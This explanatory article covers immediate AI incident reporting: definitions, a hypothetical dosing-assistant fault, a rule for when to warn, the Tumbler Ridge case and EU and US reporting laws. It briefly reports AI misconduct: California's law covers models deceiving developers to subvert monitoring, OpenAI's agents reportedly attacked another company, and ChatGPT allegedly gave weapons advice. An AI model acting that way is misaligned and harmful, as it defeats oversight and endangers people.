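# Immediate reporting of AI incidents and warning the public before a fix exists

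## What counts as an AI incident and who can be told about it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Incident reporting means telling someone who can act on it, such as the company that built the system, a regulator or the people in danger. Other industries have done this for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) traces the best-known voluntary scheme, for American aviation, back to 1975.

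Most reporting systems exist to help an industry learn from its failures or to hold it accountable for them, and a report that arrives weeks late can still keep much of its value for either purpose. Immediate reporting is meant to protect people who are still using a system that has done something dangerous. Someone usually knows about the danger before anyone knows the cause, and well before a fix exists.

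A hypothetical hospital uses an AI dosing assistant that reads a patient's record and proposes a dose of a blood thinner. After an update, the assistant treats some weights entered in pounds as kilograms. For a patient who weighs 70 kilograms (154 pounds), it now proposes the dose for someone who weighs 154 kilograms, more than twice the right amount. Too much of a blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding.

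### Harm, near harm and hazard

If a patient receives that dose and bleeds, everyone agrees that an AI incident has occurred. The two best-known definitions differ on whether it is also an incident when somebody catches the dose in time.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident, which requires actual harm, direct or indirect. The harm can be injury to physical or mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

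The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020 and draws largely on press accounts, counts near misses as incidents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. They call a danger without such an event an "issue". An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this condition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not.

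*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) presents a third position, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Dixon and Frase keep the OECD's definition of an incident but object to classifying near misses as hazards. They define a near miss as an event, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty crossing, and a hazard as an unsafe condition. They would require companies to report near misses and make hazard reporting voluntary.

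Applied to the dosing assistant, the definitions come out like this:

| What happens | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) | Dixon and Frase (CSET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient receives the double dose and bleeds | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A pharmacist spots the dose and cancels it | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Near miss |
| The assistant's own dose limit blocks the order | Hazard | Usually no incident | Near miss |
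| A tester finds the unit error before any hospital installs the update | Hazard | Issue | Hazard |

The pharmacist's catch is harder to classify than the table suggests. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an "AI system" can include the human operators and the workflow around the software. If the hospital bought the assistant on the understanding that a pharmacist checks every dose, someone could argue that the check is a built-in safeguard that worked as intended, so the near miss should not be counted.

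Incidents that do no harm are important for early warning. A wrong dose that a pharmacist cancels comes from the same error as one that a patient receives, and the next patient is in the same danger either way. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI failures follow anything like that pattern, a duty to report only harmful incidents would miss about four in five. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is mainly about harm done, while the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 includes one kind of deceptive model behaviour even if it has hurt no one.

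Risk and malfunction are also distinct from an incident. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be, so the dosing assistant carries some risk from the day the hospital installs it. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended, even if it has no consequences, as when a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on. An incident can also happen without a malfunction, for example when a fraudster uses a deepfake tool that works exactly as its makers designed it.

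Public counts of AI incidents call for some caution because they are mostly drawn from news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's language models sort about a thousand AI-related news events a day and keep around ten as incidents or hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that both this monitor and the AI Incident Database include some material that doesn't describe a discrete incident, but it treats their totals as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm because so much goes unreported. Events in these archives are usually public already, so the archives are of little use to a hospital that needs to hear about a fault today.

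### Who sees what

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the system; EU law usually calls it the "provider". The dosing assistant may have two developers, one that trained a language model and a smaller one that built the medical product on it. The product's developer knows what changed in the update and may be able to compare logs from many hospitals. But it does not see when a patient bleeds, and a doubled dose does not stand out in the logs.

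The hospital is the operator, the organisation that puts the system to use (the "deployer" in EU law). It holds the patient records and knows whether staff follow or override the assistant's proposals, but it cannot tell whether other hospitals have the same problem. The end users are the doctors and nurses who rely on the output. One of them will probably be the first to think a dose looks odd, based on a handful of patients.

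Patients are affected parties, a term that covers anyone harmed or exposed, including people who never used the system. A patient knows about the bruising but may not know that software proposed the dose. An outside researcher who tests the product on invented patients could find the unit error without anyone being injured, and without knowing which hospitals use the product. An authority, such as a medical device regulator, may have the power to demand answers and can compare accounts from different hospitals once someone reports them.

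Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm, and that some incidents with diffuse effects are discovered only if the people affected report them. Those people seldom go to the authorities first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. For the dosing assistant, the hospital is the equivalent of the retailer.

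*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues cite the figure as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring.

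The Microsoft study found that people detected 38.3% of incidents, but this is not the proportion of AI harms that humans catch. In Microsoft's records, an incident is a service fault, which is narrower than AI harm. Among the severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand, 49.8% were degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output or a faulty content filter. The people who detected incidents included Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers. Nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and the data stop in early 2024, so the share may well have changed.

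In that 14.5% of cases, the service returns an answer and no error message, and Chen and colleagues note that users are often the ones who notice the problem. The dosing error is of this kind, so a monitor that tracks crashes and slow responses would not detect the assistant doubling the doses.

### The proposal that everyone should report

One way to gather such scattered knowledge is to ask everyone for it. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, made that case and is the source of the idea that all actors should report. It proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Developers and operators would be legally required to report certain incidents. Organisations and individuals in the field could voluntarily report what the law doesn't require. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own accessible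 channel. In the example, the developer and the hospital would have to report a covered incident, a pharmacist could voluntarily report a cancelled order, and a patient's daughter could fill in the public form.

The argument is that each kind of reporting is inadequate on its own. A legal duty misses whatever its drafters did not foresee. Citizen reports are patchy and hard to compare. Voluntary schemes collect too little. Dixon and Frase give an example from medicine, where New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system covered only events involving death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, so the legal duty probably does not explain the whole gap.

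The proposal aims to produce better data for research and safety rules. Dixon and Frase want prompt reports to an independent outside body, but they set no deadline. They expressly leave aside complaints to companies and internal tickets. This is a sensible way to learn what goes wrong over several years, but it omits the most useful call for a nurse looking at a strange dose at two in the morning, which is to the hospital's own pharmacy and from there to the developer.

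### Reports, notices and public warnings

A report is a message about an incident or a risk, sent to an authority or up the chain to an operator or developer. The nurse's call to the pharmacy and the hospital's letter to the regulator are both reports. The AI Incident Database instead uses "report" to mean a source document, such as a newspaper article.

A notice goes to the particular end users, operators or affected parties who are exposed. For example, the developer writes to the other hospitals that run the assistant, and the hospital phones the patients whose doses may be wrong. A public warning goes to everyone, when nobody can identify or reach all the people exposed. The hospital doesn't need a public warning because it has a list of its patients. If the same software were a free phone app with no record of its users, a public warning might be the developer's only way to reach them.

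Sending one of these messages does not remove the need for another. A developer can report an incident to a regulator within the hour and still not have told any other hospital.

### From the first wrong dose to the last update

Suppose the update goes out on day 1 and the assistant proposes its first doubled dose that evening. This is the occurrence. Detection happens on day 2, when a nurse questions a dose, though it might still be a typing mistake. On day 3 a pharmacist finds the same error in three other orders. The hospital has now reached awareness, the moment at which an organisation knows enough for a reporting deadline to start. That afternoon staff switch the assistant off for blood thinners, which is both containment and an example of interim remediation, a measure that reduces harm until someone repairs the fault.

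The hospital calls the developer on day 4, and the developer's engineers reproduce the error without understanding it. The developer becomes aware of the incident that day, one day after the hospital did. It sends the other hospitals a first notice on day 5. Its engineers trace the cause to the units on day 8 and release a fix on day 12. Full mitigation comes on day 26, when the last hospital installs the fix and the repair has reached everyone exposed. Closure comes later, when the investigation is over and nobody has anything left to do.

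In practice, a first notice can go out before containment, and the dates can be vague. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft reporting template includes fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates without formally defining them, so an "end date" might mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. Engineers' records are similarly ambiguous. The life cycle that Chen and colleagues describe runs from detection through triage and diagnosis to mitigation, with no separate step for telling anyone outside, and "mitigation" there often means a stopgap. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents they studied, but engineers resolved only 7.6% with a code fix. More often they improvised or went back to an earlier version, so a ticket marked "mitigated" can describe a fault that is still there.

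"Before full mitigation" means any time between awareness of the incident and when the fix reaches those exposed. In the example, that is day 3 to day 26. The other hospitals know nothing until the notice reaches them on day 5, and even then nobody can tell them the cause.

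## Why danger to life calls for notice before the facts are complete

On day 3 of the dosing example, a notice to the other hospitals could have included only the fact that the assistant had proposed some doubled doses of a blood thinner. A pharmacist with no other reason to check doses could then have started comparing each order with the patient's weight. She wouldn't have needed to know that the software confused pounds with kilograms, which the engineers didn't know until day 8.

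The harm also grows while the developer investigates, because every hospital that still uses the assistant handles more orders each day. A company that is slow to fix a billing error can refund the money later, but nobody can make up for a death. If the warning turns out to be mistaken, the developer can withdraw it, and the hospitals will have lost mostly time.

This argument applies only while a possibly fatal danger continues and the people exposed can act to avoid it. Once every hospital has switched the assistant off and checked its patients, an explanation of the cause can wait until it is accurate.

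Public health agencies have long had to act on incomplete data. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that governments needed a basis for decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic even though the data could not support precise real-time estimates. They argue that decisions about AI incidents also "cannot wait for perfect data". They are discussing how to tell whether a type of harm is rare or spreading, not whether to warn about a single fault. But the mean reporting delay for the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents they studied was 170 days, which shows how slowly a public record can form.

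### What "immediately" means in older laws

The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires firms to report a danger before they are sure of it. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must "immediately" inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the Commission's interpretation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), firms must report "even when no final determination of the risk is possible" and should not wait for an injury. One of its examples of a defect is a garage exhaust fan that fails, for unknown reasons, to clear dangerous levels of carbon monoxide. The fan counts as defective because people rely on it. The dosing assistant's case is similar on day 4, when the engineers can reproduce the error but can't explain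 it.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours, and some AI laws now set the same limit for imminent danger to life. Before the 24 hours begin, however, a firm that is unsure whether it has anything to report may investigate for 10 working days, or longer if it can justify the delay. The rule also allows up to five working days for information to pass from the employee who receives it to the responsible executive. One after the other, these periods last about three weeks, by which time the developer of the dosing assistant would have released its fix. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's current guidance, *Duty To Report Questions*, keeps the 24 hours and the 10 working days but encourages firms to report while they are still investigating.

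Aviation law allows less delay. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The duty covers accidents and a list of serious incidents that may have hurt nobody, such as an in-flight fire or an airliner landing on a taxiway. It also covers an overdue aircraft that the operator believes has had an accident, though nothing may be known except that it hasn't arrived. The operator gives details such as the number of dead only "if available", and has 10 days to file a full report on an accident.

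The aviation rule shows that an industry can send a quick first message and give a considered account later. It is weaker evidence for warning the people in danger, because it seems to exist mainly to help investigators find the cause. The operator must also preserve the wreckage until they take charge of it. Similarly, a firm can meet the consumer product duty by reporting within 24 hours without its customers being told. The Commission generally may not publish what a firm reports unless the firm agrees or the Commission takes legal action, reaches a settlement, or makes a public health or safety finding.

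The best-known duty to protect a person in danger comes from a murder case. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore told the campus police, who detained Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October. The California Supreme Court had to decide whether these facts, which her parents alleged, could support a claim.

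In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, Tobriner (1976) held for the majority that the parents could sue because nobody had warned their daughter, even though the therapist, Moore, had told the police. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The ruling sets no fixed deadline and requires only what is reasonable in the circumstances.

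The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than they are right. Tobriner accepted that such predictions are difficult, but he called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". The same court had recently required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. Tobriner saw no conflict, because a warning does not take away the patient's liberty. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence, since he considered all such predictions unreliable.

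Buckner and Firestone (2000) recall in *Where the Public Peril Begins* that many observers first saw the decision as an aberration that other courts would not follow. Many other US states have since adopted some version of it.

### A rule for deciding when to warn

Tobriner's phrase "reasonable price" doesn't specify how many unnecessary warnings are too many. If the harms of warning and of not warning are both deaths, a simple calculation can give the limit.

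Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *r* the deaths per day if it is, and *c* the share of those deaths that a warning prevents. Let *w* be the deaths per day that the warning itself causes, because people stop using a tool that was helping them. On average, a day of warning saves *p* × *r* × *c* lives and costs *w*. The rule is to warn when

*p* · *r* · *c* > *w*.

To apply it to the dosing assistant, suppose that the developer knows less than it did in the earlier timeline. It has heard about a few odd doses, can't reproduce them, and will need three days to find out whether the fault is real. The fix, if it needs one, is nine days away. All the numbers here are invented:

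- The developer puts the chance of a real fault at one in five (*p* = 0.2).
- A real fault would kill one patient every two days across all the hospitals (*r* = 0.5).
- A warning would prevent 60% of those deaths (*c* = 0.6), since some hospitals would miss it.
- The warning would cause about one death a month (*w* = 0.03 a day), because staff who work out doses by hand make mistakes that the assistant would have avoided.

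Warning now would save an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06 lives a day, which is twice the harm from warning, so the rule favours it. But the total benefit depends on what the developer does with the warning afterwards. The table compares three policies with never warning.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Warn now and keep the warning up for all nine days | 9 × (0.06 − 0.03) | 0.27 |
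| Wait three days, then warn for six days if the fault is real | 0.2 × 6 × (0.3 − 0.03) | 0.324 |
| Warn now, and withdraw after three days if the fault is not real | 3 × (0.06 − 0.03) + 0.324 | 0.414 |

The 0.3 in the second row is *r* × *c*, the lives that a warning saves each day once the fault is certain.

Waiting for certainty saves more lives on average than warning now and leaving the warning in place. An early warning saves an expected 0.09 lives over the first three days. But four times out of five there is no fault, and leaving the warning in place then leads to deaths for another six days with no benefit, an expected loss of 0.8 × 6 × 0.03 = 0.144 lives. So the case for speed depends on the developer's willingness to tell the hospitals it was wrong.

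The break-even probability is *w* / (*r* × *c*) = 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1. The developer should warn during the three days of uncertainty if the chance that the fault is real is above one in ten, and wait if it is lower. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the market. If twice as many hospitals use the assistant, twice as many lives depend on the choice, but *r* and *w* both double and the break-even stays at 0.1.

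The warning does more harm than good at *p* = 0.2 if hospitals respond so poorly that it prevents less than 30% of the deaths. The result also depends on the investigation taking three days whether or not the developer warns hospitals. A warning might speed up the investigation, because other hospitals would look for the error and report what they found, or slow it down, if they all stopped using the assistant and produced no more cases.

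The calculation also assumes that a withdrawn warning has no lasting effect, but staff may be slower to believe the next one. Suppose each false alarm leads to *k* later deaths because staff trust warnings less. An early warning saves 0.09 more lives on average than waiting and has a 0.8 chance of being false, so it is worth sending only if *k* is below about 0.11.

Finally, the developer will usually be the one to estimate *p*, and it has commercial reasons to hope that the number is low. Outsiders can at least ask what the estimate was and what it was based on.

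### False alarms, lost benefits, panic and blame

A developer that follows the rule will often look foolish. At *p* = 0.2, four out of five warnings are false, and at the break-even point nine out of ten are. Psychiatrists made a similar complaint in 1976, and Tobriner's answer still seems right: warnings can be wrong more often than right and still save lives on balance. The policy is uncomfortable to defend to customers, though, and may damage their trust. It should help to state plainly in the notice that the fault is only suspected, and to send it only to people who can act on it.

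The term *w* in the formula already covers the loss of a useful tool, and its size depends heavily on what the notice asks people to do. If the developer tells hospitals to stop using the assistant, staff have to calculate every dose by hand. If it asks pharmacists to check the patient's weight on blood-thinner orders, the hospitals keep most of the benefit. Suppose this narrower request causes only 0.005 deaths a day but prevents half as many deaths from the fault as stopping use would. The break-even probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, so the developer can justify the narrower request on much weaker evidence. It could make that request first, then tell hospitals to switch the assistant off if the evidence of a fault gets stronger.

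A warning can also kill people if it causes panic. A patient who hears on the news that hospital software is overdosing people may stop taking a blood thinner and have a stroke. Such deaths should be counted in *w*. They are a good reason to tell hospitals first and to phone the affected patients before they hear it from a journalist, but a poor reason to tell nobody. Anyone who opposes a warning because people might panic should be able to say what the frightened people would do and roughly how many of them it would harm.

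A developer whose product may turn out to be sound can fairly worry about being blamed before the facts are known. Consumer product law addresses this worry. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm that reports "need not admit, or may specifically deny" that its information shows a defect, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission tells firms that many reports lead to no corrective action. Together with the confidentiality rules, this removes much of the reason to delay a report to the regulator.

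The formula gives weaker support for notifying customers, who will see the product's name and may tell others. A developer with a sound product can lose sales that way, and the formula ignores this loss because it counts only deaths. Ignoring lost sales is reasonable when patients may be bleeding to death, but less so when a fault could at worst cause a mild rash.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

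The worry about blame is more serious when the suspected danger is a person. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about a threat from a customer, which is different from warning customers about a model malfunction.

Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Some wanted to, but management decided against it and OpenAI closed the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local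 secondary school, before killing herself. She also wounded 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI's criterion for going to the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company maintains that the account did not meet it. Imminence is an odd requirement under the decision rule, which counts a death in eight months as much as one tomorrow. Requiring imminence makes sense if waiting will bring better information, as it does for the developer that can settle the question in three days or the therapist who will see the patient again next week. OpenAI had closed the account and would learn nothing more from it, so its decision in June not to call the police was in practice final. Van Rootselaar had a second account, but the company found it only after her name became public.

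O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. OpenAI had begun work on the criteria several months earlier, before the attack, but O'Leary does not mention reviewing accounts already banned under the old ones. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities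 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

Nobody knows whether a call would have saved anyone. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, asserting that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Mother Jones (2026) was more doubtful. Police already knew of Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they had also confiscated guns there and later returned them, though she did not use those guns in the attack. In the Tarasoff case, too, the police heard about the threat, met the man and let him go. The value of *c* in the rule may have been low.

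A low *c* does not rule out a referral, because many lives may depend on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would kill five people, that a referral would prevent one attack in ten, and that one referral in 10,000 would itself lead to a death, perhaps because a police visit went wrong. If only deaths count, OpenAI should refer anyone whose chance of carrying out an attack is above 1 in 5,000. Near that threshold, for each person who was going to carry out an attack, the police would investigate thousands who were never going to hurt anyone.

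A rule that counts only deaths is inadequate here, because the privacy case against a lower threshold is about harms that don't kill. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that people write about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal". People also tell ChatGPT things that they might not tell anyone else. OpenAI has also argued that officers who arrive unannounced can distress a young person, an argument that the law firm Edelson quotes and criticises in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police often mishandle the reports they get.

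Troubled people may also stop confiding. The Tarasoff court took this risk seriously, and wanted therapists to break a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and then discreetly. Unlike a therapist, who has met the patient, OpenAI's reviewers see only what someone types, and ChatGPT had more than 800 million users at the time of the attack. Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. Whether or not that was the motive, a much lower threshold would probably mean reporting thousands of cases.

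These are strong reasons not to refer everyone above 1 in 5,000, but weaker reasons not to report this account, since several of the people who had read the conversations wanted to call the police and OpenAI now says it would do so. Changing who receives the report might also help. Mother Jones describes threat assessment teams, in which mental health and police specialists gather more information before deciding how to intervene. A referral to such a team should do less harm to an innocent user than a police visit, so a company could justify the referral on weaker evidence.

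Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot company owes the public a duty like a therapist's. The victims' families filed seven suits in San Francisco in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September (The New York Times, 2026). The April suits also allege that ChatGPT was dangerously defective (Michigan Public, 2026). In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described new allegations that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies. If these claims are true, OpenAI's product also failed, but the staff debate in June 2025 was still about the threat from a user.

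British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents. The company is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). David Eby, the province's premier, has called for a national threshold for when an AI company must alert the authorities about a user, rather than leaving the decision to companies.

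## Which events the law requires to be reported, and how fast

The laws written specifically for AI incidents require the company behind an AI system to tell an authority when the system has played a part in harm. They do not answer Eby's question of when a company must report a user who seems dangerous. The European Union has two such duties, one for developers of high-risk systems and one for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will apply from the beginning of 2027.

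The deadlines for a first report range from 24 hours to 15 days, but they apply only if the event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. The best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, may not meet the definition in either Europe or California.

### High-risk systems in the EU

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act binds developers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and scoring creditworthiness. They must report any "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

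- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where it occurred. The report is due "immediately" after the developer establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The outer limit is normally 15 days from the day the developer becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the developer must report immediately even if it only suspects that the system caused the incident. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU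 law that harms people's shared interests in several countries.

The word "indirectly" widens the reporting duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The Commission also counts a hospital stay, or a longer stay than planned, as serious harm to health. It would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors, and it would count interference with fundamental rights only if it is significant and large-scale. A hiring system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity would qualify.

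Article 73 would not cover a death involving the dosing assistant. If an AI system is a medical device, its developer has to report only fundamental-rights breaches under the AI Act, and deaths are reported through the separate system for medical devices. Article 73 does not apply at all to cars and aircraft, which also have their own rules. The Commission's draft makes a further exception for AI that helps to run water, gas and electricity supplies, because other EU laws already require many of the companies involved to send a first warning within 24 hours. Under the draft, the two-day limit for critical infrastructure would rarely apply.

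Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but developers seem to have little or nothing to report under it yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July, left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

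Many systems will be exempt from the duty even after those dates. Systems already on the market come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that a company launched in 2026 and never redesigned might therefore never come under Article 73.

Developers also have no settled guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft for comment on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft isn't binding, and several of its lists of examples end in empty brackets.

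### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. Article 55 already applies, unlike Article 73.

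The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" means. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets these limits for a first report:

| What the model led to, or probably led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
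| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. This can happen before the incident is fully mitigated. For example, a developer might repair its model and consider the incident resolved while some hospitals are still using the old version.

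The reporting deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If the dosing assistant runs on a model with systemic risk, the company that trained the model may have to report a patient's death to the AI Office, though the company that built the medical product has no such duty under the AI Act. The model's developer is further from the patient and will probably hear about the death last. If it learns on day 8 that its model was involved, its first report is due on day 18, six days after the fix came out.

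The AI Office has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of $10 billion could pay up to $300 million. The Code is voluntary, so a developer that misses its 10-day limit has not necessarily broken the law. The AI Office would still have to show that the delay was "undue".

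### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 binds developers of frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
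- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain types
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

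Under SB 53, when such an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the threat. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but the law doesn't require any updates or a final report.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), which is small by European standards. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

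New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, according to *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta's 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. They will therefore require earlier reports but cover hardly any events that California's law leaves out. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

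| | EU: Article 73 | EU: Article 55 with the Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act; Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents | Essentially the same as in California |
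| When | 2, 10 or 15 days after awareness of the incident; a complete report later if the first was incomplete | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after awareness of the model's involvement; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; amendments optional | 72 hours |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority; the AI Office if one company made both the system and its general-purpose model | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, police or another suitable authority | State authorities |
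| Maximum fine | Depends on national law; 3% of turnover or €15 million where the AI Office supervises | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Formally August 2026; in practice December 2027 at the earliest | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | Beginning of 2027 |

### Ten days after a death, 24 hours before one

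In the EU, a developer must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, and no later than 10 days after the death. California requires a report within 24 hours when a death is imminent. If someone has died and the danger is over, a Californian developer has 15 days, five more than the EU allows.

The Californian limit is also narrow because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. A developer that finds a fault that will probably kill someone tomorrow has no duty to report it under SB 53 unless the fault involves the kind of deception the law covers. The dosing assistant's unit error probably wouldn't qualify even after several deaths, because it is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense and a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

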